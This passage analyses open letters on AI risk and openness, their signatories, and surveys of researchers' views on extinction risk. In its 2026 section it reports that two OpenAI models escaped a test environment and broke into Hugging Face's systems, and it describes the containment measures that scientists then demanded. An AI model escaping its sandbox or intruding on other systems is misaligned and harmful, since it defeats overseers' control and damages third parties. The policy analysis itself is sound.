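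The signatories could therefore agree only that "open, responsible and transparent approaches" will be critical to safety. The statement's last line, "openness is an antidote, not a poison," is much bolder. It omits the earlier admission that open models carry risks, and it presents openness as a remedy rather than one part of safety. It is the line Wodecki quoted.

### What the signatories left out

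The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness does not use the words "extinction" or "existential," or mention the pause letter or the CAIS statement. The signatories did not name a company, a law, the executive order or the summit, and they proposed no rule. They asked for investment without giving a sum or saying who should pay, whereas LAION's petition had specified a supercomputer with 100,000 processors. Most importantly, they set no limit on what a developer should release, so an official who agreed with the whole statement would still not know whether to let a company publish a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

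A more specific statement would probably have drawn fewer signatures. Addressing limits on openness would have divided supporters of staged release from people who wanted everything open, and dismissing the risk of extinction would have driven away anyone who took it seriously. CAIS had made a similar compromise in May, when it asked people to agree on a risk without proposing a remedy.

Mozilla was more specific once it had a decision to influence. In March 2024 it published a letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, timed to appear while the US Commerce Department was collecting comments on open models. Mozilla also announced a longer submission that would respond to the argument from "unknown unknown" security risks, meaning dangers that nobody has yet identified. The Joint Statement does not reply to that argument, although the argument is a large part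 of the case for restricting future models.

### How the organisers linked it to existential risk

Surman and François connected the statement to the risk letters in *A Third Way on AI*, an essay they published on Mozilla's blog on 7 November. They warned that open-source AI faced a major threat because some people "use the fear of existential risk" to propose measures that "would shut down open-source AI". They named nobody in that sentence, but they linked to an article on fear-mongering in AI regulation and a report on Sam Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023.

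A day later, Surman (2023) addressed the measure more explicitly in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate. He argued that "a restrictive licensing regime for AI" would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. The same page links to Altman's testimony.

The links suggest that the organisers were thinking of OpenAI and its proposal for licensing more than of the Future of Life Institute or CAIS. They worried that companies would use people's fear of extinction to argue for licences, and that legislators would then write licences that no open developer could obtain. A person could sign the CAIS statement because they wanted others to take the risk of extinction seriously, without wanting licensing. Altman connects the two campaigns, because he proposed licensing in mid-May and signed the CAIS statement two weeks later.

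The essay offers a middle way between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear", based on regulation, competition and open source. Surman and François welcomed the executive order that had alarmed Riedl. They thought it balanced present risks against "longer-term, more speculative" ones, and they liked its instruction to the Commerce Department to study both the benefits and the risks of open models. They were less happy with the summit, where they saw too much reliance on self-regulation and some interest in licensing large language models. They cited the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that licensing would concentrate the industry further and might make AI's risks worse.

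They also restated the Joint Statement in more cautious terms than the original. According to them, it acknowledged that open source and open science are "neither a silver bullet nor a danger", although the statement itself had called openness "an antidote". They softened its criticism of the idea that proprietary control is the only path, calling this "naive, and maybe even dangerous". They added that open source is not a panacea and that powerful firms can twist it to consolidate their position. But they went further than the statement on the abuse of proprietary technologies. The statement observed that people abuse these technologies too, while the essay claims that internet history shows they are "just as likely to be abused". The essay gives no figures to support this claim about frequency.

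The Senate submission by Surman, one of the organisers, also shows why the signatories would have struggled to agree on a rule. He wanted binding rules that would cover open-source developers, and he accepted "minimum criteria of responsible release" for all projects, without saying what these should be. He doubted that governments should regulate only the applications of AI, because some faults arise when the original developer trains the model, and that developer is usually best placed to correct them. LeCun, the best-known signatory, by contrast wanted regulators to concentrate on products and applications.

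The organisers continued the work in smaller groups. In February 2024, more than 40 scholars and practitioners, including LeCun, met at Columbia to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. A later meeting dealt directly with safety, and François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published its proceedings in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. AI News (2026) reported that Mozilla also signed the company letter of July 2026. That letter repeats the argument from scrutiny, but it also asks policymakers not to treat distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another, as a form of theft. Willison found this request surprising.

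### Was anyone defending proprietary control as the only path?

The signatories did not say who held the view they called naive. CBS News reported a similar view, that AI is so dangerous it "should be built by just a few", but attributed it to unnamed "others". The two views may differ, since the few builders need not be private companies.

The best-known proposals of 2023 would have given control to public authorities. *A+AI* (2024), a survey of threats from AI and possible remedies, lists a US licensing agency, the six-month pause, an indefinite worldwide freeze and an international watchdog like the one for atomic energy. A freeze would stop both OpenAI and LAION. Licensing is closer to what the signatories attacked, because companies with closed models could get licences more easily, but the government would still decide who could build AI.

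A paper from the same month is the fairest comparison, because it was the most detailed plan by eminent scientists on the risk side. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first released it in October under the title *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and the journal Science published a revised version in May 2024. They wanted duties to increase with a system's power:

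- For small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, governments should avoid "undue bureaucratic hurdles".
- Developers of the most powerful current systems should register them, report incidents and give outsiders access to test them.
- For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control, governments should be ready to license or halt development. They should also be able to require access controls, and security strong enough to stop hackers who work for states, "until adequate protections are ready".

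Bengio and colleagues also asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Their proposals do not imply trust in proprietary control. They wanted whistleblower protections and legal liability because they did not expect companies to restrain themselves, and in the revised version they put the burden of proving safety on developers. They also warned that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could entrench global inequality.

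They did not mention open-source models, but the measures for exceptionally capable systems would exclude open weights, because guarding a file against foreign intelligence services is pointless if the developer has already published it. The authors therefore treated closed weights as necessary for those systems, at least for a time, but not sufficient. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute went further and urged governments before the summit to act on open-source models that already existed.

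The Joint Statement's sentence does not address this position. A signatory could deny that proprietary control is the only path to safety and still have no answer to the claim that some future model will be too dangerous to publish. The two groups disagreed most sharply about whether such a level of capability exists and who should decide when a model has reached it. The signatories disagreed among themselves about release, so they could not have settled these questions in a common text.

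The summit's hosts did not hold the view either. Oliver Dowden, the UK's deputy prime minister, said there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way", according to Wodecki. The UK government's record of the first day lists transparency and help for research among the benefits of open models. Its account of the science session recommends discussing open and closed release "but not too heatedly", adds that a model's size matters, and warns against the kind of concentrated power that developed on the internet.

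Some participants doubted that open release could continue. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the session on unpredictable advances, had benefited from open-source operating systems as a young computer scientist but wondered whether the same practice could survive with large AI models. Another participant called for more open-source development. Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, written after a later summit, accurately recalls that open-source AI "was framed as a risk" at Bletchley but omits the support it received there.

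### What a CAIS signatory could accept

The CAIS statement commits its signatories to a priority but not to any method, so nothing in the Joint Statement strictly contradicts it. However, people fear extinction from AI for different reasons, which are likely to affect how they see openness. Someone who fears misuse, such as terrorists engineering a pandemic, has grounds to want fewer copies of a dangerous model, while someone who fears that companies will lose control of their own systems may welcome outsiders who can inspect them.

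| Claim in the Joint Statement | Someone who fears misuse | Someone who fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Open models carry risks | Accepts | Accepts |
| Public access and scrutiny make technology safer | Rejects it for the weights of dangerous models | Accepts the part about scrutiny, and may doubt the part about access |
| Proprietary control is not the only path | Accepts, if public licensing counts as another path | Accepts, and may see company secrecy as part of the problem |
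| The wrong regulation, passed in haste, can concentrate power | Accepts, but may think delay worse | Accepts, but may think delay worse |
| Invest in independent research and monitoring | Accepts | Accepts |
| Make it easier for new developers to start | Doubts, since safeguards may vary | Doubts, since more developers are harder to coordinate |
| Openness is an antidote, not a poison | Rejects | Accepts only if it is one remedy among several |

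A CAIS signatory could therefore accept most of the text, and Audrey Tang signed both statements without contradiction. The main obstacles are the general claim about access and the closing slogan. A supporter of the Joint Statement could also sign the CAIS sentence, because "future harms" and "society-scale harm" are broad enough to include extinction. LeCun rejected the concern with extinction, but the same broad wording let him sign the Joint Statement without conceding anything on that point.

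## Who signed, and how signature lists claim scientific authority

The Joint Statement leaves out most of what might have divided its supporters, and CAIS reduced its own text to one sentence. Texts this short contain little evidence about AI, so their influence depends heavily on their signatories. Officials' trust in such a list should depend on who signed it, how the organisers found them and what each person meant by signing.

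### Four grounds for authority

Organisers appeal to the eminence of their signatories, their number, their breadth and their independence, and most lists combine several of these.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) relied mainly on its signatories' eminence. Its press release cited textbook authors, Turing Award winners, the scientists behind every version of GPT, and Dawn Song, the most cited scholar in computer security. It is reasonable to listen to people who built a technology, but inventing a method is different from forecasting its effects, and the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree about those effects.

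A large number of signatures suggests that a view is common among experts. Readers can't check this from an open letter alone, because it doesn't show how many experts there are or how many saw the text and declined to sign. The Joint Statement's 1,821 signatories might be a large share of the people who had thought hard about open models, but they are a small share of AI researchers worldwide. Only surveys can show what the researchers who did not sign believe.

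A varied list of signatories carries weight because agreement among people who otherwise differ is unlikely to reflect one faction's interests. CAIS advertised that its signatories included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, as well as AI professors from Chinese universities. But each signatory from outside AI lowers the share with technical knowledge. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, but so did the founder of Virgin, a former US national security adviser and Prince Harry, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The last three signatures show that the worry has spread, but they don't strengthen the technical case.

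Independence is the hardest of the four to combine with expertise. A few companies hold the most advanced models, so the people who know those models best usually work for one of those companies. Professors are freer to speak but often have to judge the models from outside. A September 2025 call for international "red lines" had more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel Prize winners. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but the chief executives had not.

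### Boundary work on both sides

Anyone who counts the scientists on a list must first decide who is a scientist. In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this kind of decision "boundary work". He meant that scientists publicly credit science with particular methods, values or knowledge to set it apart from what they call non-science. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he was competing with the clergy for public authority, but that it was theoretical and pursued for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Gieryn concluded that scientists draw the line differently depending on their opponent and on whether they want to extend their authority, exclude rivals or keep outsiders from controlling research.

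The Center for AI Safety's website labels each signatory as either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure", and more than half of the first 50 names have the scientist label. It lists Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as scientists, but not Sam Altman, who also runs one. Martin Hellman, who won his Turing Award for cryptography, is among the other notable figures. Yet in its press release, the center counted him among its three Turing Award winners, using his prize as evidence of scientific support.

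Critics of the risk letters also drew boundaries. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products but leave research alone, a distinction that fits Gieryn's account of scientists protecting their autonomy. When LeCun called the proposed pause obscurantism, he was placing its supporters among the historical opponents of knowledge. Ng, more politely, wrote a week after the CAIS statement that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed it, but he asked for a conversation about "realistic risks". He disputed whether extinction was a realistic subject for experts to discuss, without questioning the signatories' credentials.

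In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the signatories' interests. They argued that the industry leaders who signed were best placed to prevent the danger they described, and that the rules they proposed would cement their own power. This objection is strong against the chief executives but much weaker against a retired professor such as Andrew Barto, who also signed.

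### The 82 names on display

Mozilla displays 82 of the Joint Statement's 1,821 signatures under the text and links to the rest. Reporters counted more than 70 names in the first days, so the 82 are probably the founding signatories with a few additions.

The table below sorts the signatories by role. People who research AI systems count as AI researchers, whether they work for a university, a company or a non-profit. Company founders and chief executives count as company staff, even if they also do research. The table groups everyone else by the affiliation printed beside their name, and Mozilla's staff count as civil society because a non-profit foundation owns its companies.

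| Role | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 16 | Yann LeCun, Stella Biderman, Deborah Raji, Irina Rish |
| Other academics | 10 | Alondra Nelson, Bruce Schneier, Eric von Hippel |
| Company staff and investors | 23 | Andrew Ng, Arthur Mensch, Anjney Midha |
| Civil society and journalism | 26 | Mark Surman, Maria Ressa, Jimmy Wales |
| Current and former officials | 4 | Jean-Noël Barrot, Audrey Tang |
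| No affiliation given | 3 | Huu Nguyen |

AI researchers therefore make up about a fifth of the names displayed. Some of the classifications are debatable. Ng is famous for his research but is listed as head of an investment firm, AI Fund, and Nicholas Lane of Flower Labs is also a Cambridge professor. Counting all such founders as researchers would raise the number of researchers to about 20, or a quarter of the total.

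Under the same rule, Hassabis, Amodei and six other company founders would not count as scientists, leaving about 20 scientists among the first 50 CAIS names, roughly twice the Joint Statement's proportion. The comparison is rough, because the organisers chose which names to show first and CAIS put its most famous scientists at the top. It still suggests that the two groups made different claims. CAIS presented the people who know AI best, while the Joint Statement's signatories called themselves "a diverse group" of scientists, policymakers, engineers, activists, entrepreneurs, educators and journalists. They claimed that openness had support across society as well as among researchers.

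Eight signatories belonged to Mozilla bodies, including the researcher Abeba Birhane, who was a Mozilla fellow. Three were from the French model developer Mistral and three from Flower Labs, which makes open-source tools for training models across many machines. Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and LAION had two each. Counting LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face as company staff, 26 of the 82 signatories worked for a business, and several of those businesses had a financial interest in open models.

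French signatories are also prominent. Besides the three people from Mistral, the list includes Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, and the head of INRIA, the national institute for computing research. One of the Mistral signatories, Cédric O, was France's digital minister until 2022. A reader who saw only the job titles might count a minister, a research institute and a start-up as three separate sources of support, although their members belonged to the same professional circles.

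### Open-source developers and critics of present harms

Surprisingly, the list includes both people who build open models and people known for exposing the damage AI does. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products and found that they misjudged the sex of up to a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later to see whether the companies had improved. In 2021, Birhane and two colleagues examined LAION-400M, a forerunner of the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, and found pornography, scenes of sexual violence and racist stereotypes. Jenia Jitsev, a founder of LAION, signed the Joint Statement alongside Birhane, who had criticised the organisation.

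The signatories did not give individual reasons, but the critics' work suggests they may have signed because researchers who look for harm need access to the systems they study. Buolamwini and Raji could measure errors in closed products by sending in photographs, but they could not look inside to find the cause. Birhane could examine LAION's data directly because LAION had published it. The Joint Statement asks for independent research and public scrutiny. Developers of open models want the same access to build things.

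The two groups also shared an opponent. In March 2023 the pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru and others, to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. Within days Bender, Gebru and their co-authors objected that the letter distracted from harms already taking place. At the end of May, the essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan brought the two complaints together, arguing that a focus on extinction neglects more urgent problems and that the proposed rules would favour large companies. Lazar is a philosopher, Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches deep learning and publishes free software for it, and Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who studies the failures of AI products. Narayanan signed the Joint Statement five months after the essay.

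However, the signatories' agreement was narrow. An auditor who wants compulsory inspections and a developer who wants fewer legal duties can both endorse "openness, transparency, and broad access", but they would probably disagree about a bill that required open projects to pay for audits. The list is good evidence that concern about secrecy extended well beyond industry, but much weaker evidence that the signatories agreed on what the law should require.

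### Size and verification

The pause letter has by far the most signatures of the three texts of 2023, about 17 times as many as the Joint Statement. The CAIS statement had more than 350 at release. The pause letter's total is a poor guide to expert support because the Future of Life Institute opened the letter to the general public. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the institute had first approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. Press reports that gave only the total did not distinguish the eminent early signatories from the later ones who made up most of the count.

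A list that anyone can join is especially vulnerable to false names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained that the malicious additions to the pause letter came after people had shared it on social media too early. The institute then tightened its procedure. Under its current rules for letters, signatories must confirm by email, software removes spam and duplicates, and a member of staff reviews each entry. A signature counts as "verified" only if the institute has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration.

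The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose list was much shorter, says it confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact. Mozilla's page doesn't mention verification. Three of its 82 displayed entries lack an affiliation, and Huu Nguyen's has a stray semicolon where one should be. These errors suggest light editing, though nobody appears to have complained of a forged name. Verifying signatures cannot establish that a signatory read the text carefully or agreed with all of it.

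### People who signed on both sides

Two of the Joint Statement's 82 displayed signatories, Audrey Tang and Bruce Schneier, also signed the CAIS statement. The 1,739 names that Mozilla does not display may include others.

Schneier, a security expert at Harvard's Berkman Center, regretted his CAIS signature within two days. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought governments could spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics. Then he saw headlines saying that experts feared extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI posed that risk at all, and that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that the harms of existing systems deserved more weight. He ended by telling himself to stop signing group statements,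 but he signed the Joint Statement five months later and was listed tenth.

His case weakens the CAIS list more than it supports the idea of a middle ground, because he was one of the better-known signatories and misunderstood a statement that CAIS had kept to one sentence to make clear what signatories agreed on. Tang is a better example of someone who held both positions, since nothing suggests that Tang withdrew from either. But CAIS lists Tang, a Taiwanese minister, among its other notable figures, so the two signatures show the views of an official and not the judgement of a scientist.

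Some people associated with open AI also backed statements on AI risk, though they did not sign letters on both sides. Emad Mostaque signed the CAIS statement as chief executive of Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner and the fourth name on the Joint Statement, later supported the 2025 call for red lines. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, that call asks governments to prohibit certain uses of AI, such as deploying lethal weapons, and certain behaviours, such as a system copying itself without human involvement. A person can support open models in general and still want an enforceable ban on a few dangerous uses and behaviours.

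### Why early signatories signed the pause letter

Schneier explained himself in public, but most signatories never do. Struckman and Kupiec's study of the pause letter is useful because they asked signatories to explain themselves. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, their own university, requesting a half-hour interview and offering two short online forms to people without the time. About a quarter responded. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. Everyone quoted approved how the study presented them, which guards against misquotation but also let them soften their remarks.

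Almost none of these signatories had expected a pause, and they signed for different reasons. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since each feared losing ground to its rivals. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield wanted to draw attention to AI's risks. He thought regulators would make a difference, but not a thousand signatures.

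Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong. He signed because he knew that, "given the main signatories", the letter could have a public impact. If people sign any such letter because eminent names will attract attention, the number of signatures partly measures how well the organisers recruited. An official who reads that number as a count of independent judgements will overestimate the agreement.

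The interviews also show that supporters of a pause did not always oppose openness. Phillip Isola of MIT, whom the study describes as a lifelong supporter of open-source technology, found it "deeply uncomfortable" to think about whether companies should publish such models. He said he would be more at ease if development happened only in research settings. Barto wanted strong rules for industry but insisted that they should not inhibit research, a position close to LeCun's. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, wanted transparency and oversight committees but thought that the largest models should not be open to everyone. He therefore separated scrutiny from public access, while the Joint Statement's signatories treated the two as one thing.

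### Counting citations

Citation counts are another way to compare rival lists of signatories. CAIS used them when it advertised that its signatories included the two most cited computer scientists. In 2022 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used them more systematically to compare two open letters on COVID-19. The Great Barrington Declaration opposed lockdowns and favoured protecting only the vulnerable, while the John Snow Memorandum urged governments to suppress the virus. Ioannidis checked the leading signatories of each against a database of the most cited authors in every scientific field. He found 21 of 47 for the declaration and 15 of 34 for the memorandum, about 45 per cent of each. The memorandum's signatories had far more Twitter followers, and he suggested that this had made their view look dominant.

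Critics objected that Ioannidis had himself argued against lockdowns, and that the index he used to compare online fame with citations had begun as a joke in a genomics journal. More fundamentally, he counted citations from any field, though a much-cited cardiologist is no better placed than other doctors to predict how an epidemic will unfold. Few researchers in any field had experience of a pandemic on that scale.

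Counting citations would work even less well for the AI letters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton together wrote one of the most cited papers on deep learning in 2015, so the same paper would count for both sides. Citations also reflect past work on methods, whereas the letters concern systems that do not yet exist and the policies that should govern them. A count could show that both sides include serious scientists, but the lists of signatories already show that.

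### Company employees and scientists in 2026

In 2023 the main signature lists on both sides mixed professors, executives and public figures. By 2026 these groups had begun to sign separately, and each claimed expertise on its own grounds. Companies signed the best-known defence of open weights that summer in their own names. On the risk side, employees of AI laboratories published one letter and scientists another.

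The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. A signatory could support developing these tools without wanting to use them yet. Fortune (2026) linked the letter's timing to a recent security breach in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

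All 1,134 initial signatories worked at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A plain-text copy of the list, saved the same day by the GitHub user akrolsmir as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 signatories at Anthropic (47 per cent of the total), 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Not all were researchers. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed, but so did recruiters, sales staff and programme managers. Another 267 people withheld their names, so outsiders cannot check their entries. The total had passed 1,300 by the time the Future of Life Institute published its monthly newsletter *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026).

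These signatories' authority came from what they could see at work. They had used models that no outside professor had tested, and many were helping to automate the research they described. Two of them, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, had signed the CAIS statement in 2023 as professors at Berkeley. In 2026 they signed as vice-presidents, Song at Meta and Dragan at Google. None of Meta's leaders had signed the CAIS statement, but the chief scientist of the company's AI unit was among the first names on the 2026 list.

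Signatories with this kind of access are less independent. Those who added comments did so in a personal capacity, but OpenAI agreed with those who worked there. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a company statement in which OpenAI said it expected that the world would at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to work on the tools with the government, other laboratories and "the open-source community". The letter is therefore strong evidence that many insiders, including senior ones, found the speed of progress worrying, but weaker evidence that the remedy they chose serves anyone besides their employers.

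The scientists' letter followed on 13 October. It used the traditional wording "We, the undersigned scientists", as NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Hinton, who was by then a Nobel Prize winner. Early reports counted between 200 and 400 names, while dpa-AFX reported 463 experts from 34 countries. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) put the total at 499 by 19 October.

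The October 2026 signatories made narrower and more technical requests than the risk letters of 2023. They wanted organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyber attacks to keep them "air-gapped" at first, cut off from the internet and other outside networks. They also wanted an international body to set standards for safer ways of connecting the models, and companies to be required to report every containment failure to it. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said fears about models breaking out during tests had directly prompted the letter, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The pause letter's signatories had asked the public to trust their judgement about future systems, whereas the 2026 signatories could point to break-ins that companies had already admitted. They also added cybersecurity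 researchers, who study how such break-ins happen.

The letter is about how organisations contain models, but it also matters for open weights, because a laboratory can disconnect only its own machines from the internet. Once it publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them decides whether to connect the model.

LeCun did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that he saw the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of an existential risk. This is boundary work again, since it assigns the problem to engineers, who already know how to fix faulty test environments. But the signatories had conceded much of this. They called some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger test environments could have prevented, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International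 Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They also thought models needed to behave more predictably, so safety would not depend on containment alone. LeCun's missing signature therefore does not show that he opposed isolating dangerous models during tests.

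## What surveys show about AI researchers as a whole

People choose whether to sign an open letter, so the signatories' views can differ greatly from those of the whole group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public event at Harvard University where organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. AI researchers who had answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Self-selection accounts for only part of this gap, because the audience was also a different kind of group and answered more than two years later.

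Surveyors partly avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask before they know anyone's views. They have collected considerable evidence on whether researchers see a serious risk of extinction, but almost none on whether researchers think openness is safer.

### Whom the surveyors asked

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, starting in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which invited people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, 2,052 people responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited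 by mistake.

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed a broader group in the summer of 2024 and first reported on the survey in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team emailed people whose AI papers were on a public preprint server, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

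*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey. Most of the people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Invitations | Answers analysed | Response rate |
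|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | October 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | December 2024 | 19,874 addresses | 1,580 | 10% |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Field's survey | Published February 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

The two surveys' response rates are not quite comparable, because AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question in 2023, while the UCL team counted every questionnaire that someone started. The 4,260 responses the UCL team analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people it had invited.

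### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers could therefore include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports the average answers, and the later journal article reports the share of respondents who answered 10 per cent or more.

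| Version in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause the disaster | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from that cause cannot be more probable than one from any cause. Yet the respondents' median estimate for it was higher, probably because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. A few words in the question can move the median by as much as five points, so people who quote a single figure should include the question.

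In the 2024 round, the median for the general version rose from 5 to 10 per cent, although researchers had become only somewhat more worried. In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents had already answered 10 per cent or more, so the median was just below the point where the answers jump from 5 to 10. It could double if a few respondents in every hundred gave higher answers. Across all three versions, the share answering 10 per cent or more rose from about 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024, and the mean rose from about 16.6 to 18.2 per cent. Researchers also expected machines to outperform people at every task sooner, with even odds by 2042 instead of 2047.

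A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, cited by Grace and colleagues, used different questions and found similar unease. Of 327 respondents, 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

These results support the modest claim behind the CAIS statement, that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Grace and colleagues describe the concern as "widely held within the AI research community". The results are hard to reconcile with the British Computer Society's letter, which flatly denied that AI is an existential threat, because in both 2022 and 2023 a majority of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 per cent or more.

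### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hid how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Three per cent were about existential risk, compared with 11 per cent about malicious use, 10 per cent about misuse, 9 per cent about misinformation and 7 per cent about jobs.

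*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, answers its title question in the subtitle: "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may still name disinformation first, since it is already happening. The coders also put another 4 per cent of the answers in a separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will pursue what people want and stay under their direction. Some of these respondents may have had in mind the same danger as Hinton and Bengio.

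AI Impacts' respondents ranked the dangers in much the same order. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. The two teams therefore disagree more about which question matters than about what researchers believe. If researchers rank extinction low among their worries, that is some evidence against treating it as "a global priority", but a government may reasonably prepare for an unlikely disaster that few people think about daily.

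UCL's respondents were also optimistic overall, with 54 per cent seeing more benefits than risks in AI, 33 per cent a rough balance and 9 per cent more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). However, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 48 per cent of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The pause letter has much weaker support among AI researchers than the CAIS statement. Seven months after the letter appeared, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower", the option nearest to a pause, and 30 per cent chose "somewhat slower". Another 27 per cent preferred the current speed, and 39 per cent wanted faster progress. Most respondents did not want a slowdown even though AI Impacts told them to assume that any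 change would affect all projects equally, which removed LAION's objection that secretive developers would carry on while others stopped.

By December 2024, 34 per cent of researchers surveyed wanted slower progress, 34 per cent wanted faster progress and 29 per cent wanted the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" had risen to 9 per cent. Neither the pause letter's signatories nor critics such as Ng could have claimed majority support in the field on speed. Researchers agreed far more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted society to prioritise more.

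### One set of answers, two truthful quotations

The 2024 answers on extinction and disempowerment, pooled across the three versions, divide as follows:

| Probability given | Share of 1,489 respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% |
| At least 10% but below 25% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% |

Half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something comparable. A quarter saw at least a 25 per cent chance, and the average was 18 per cent. A CAIS signatory could truthfully cite these figures to a minister.

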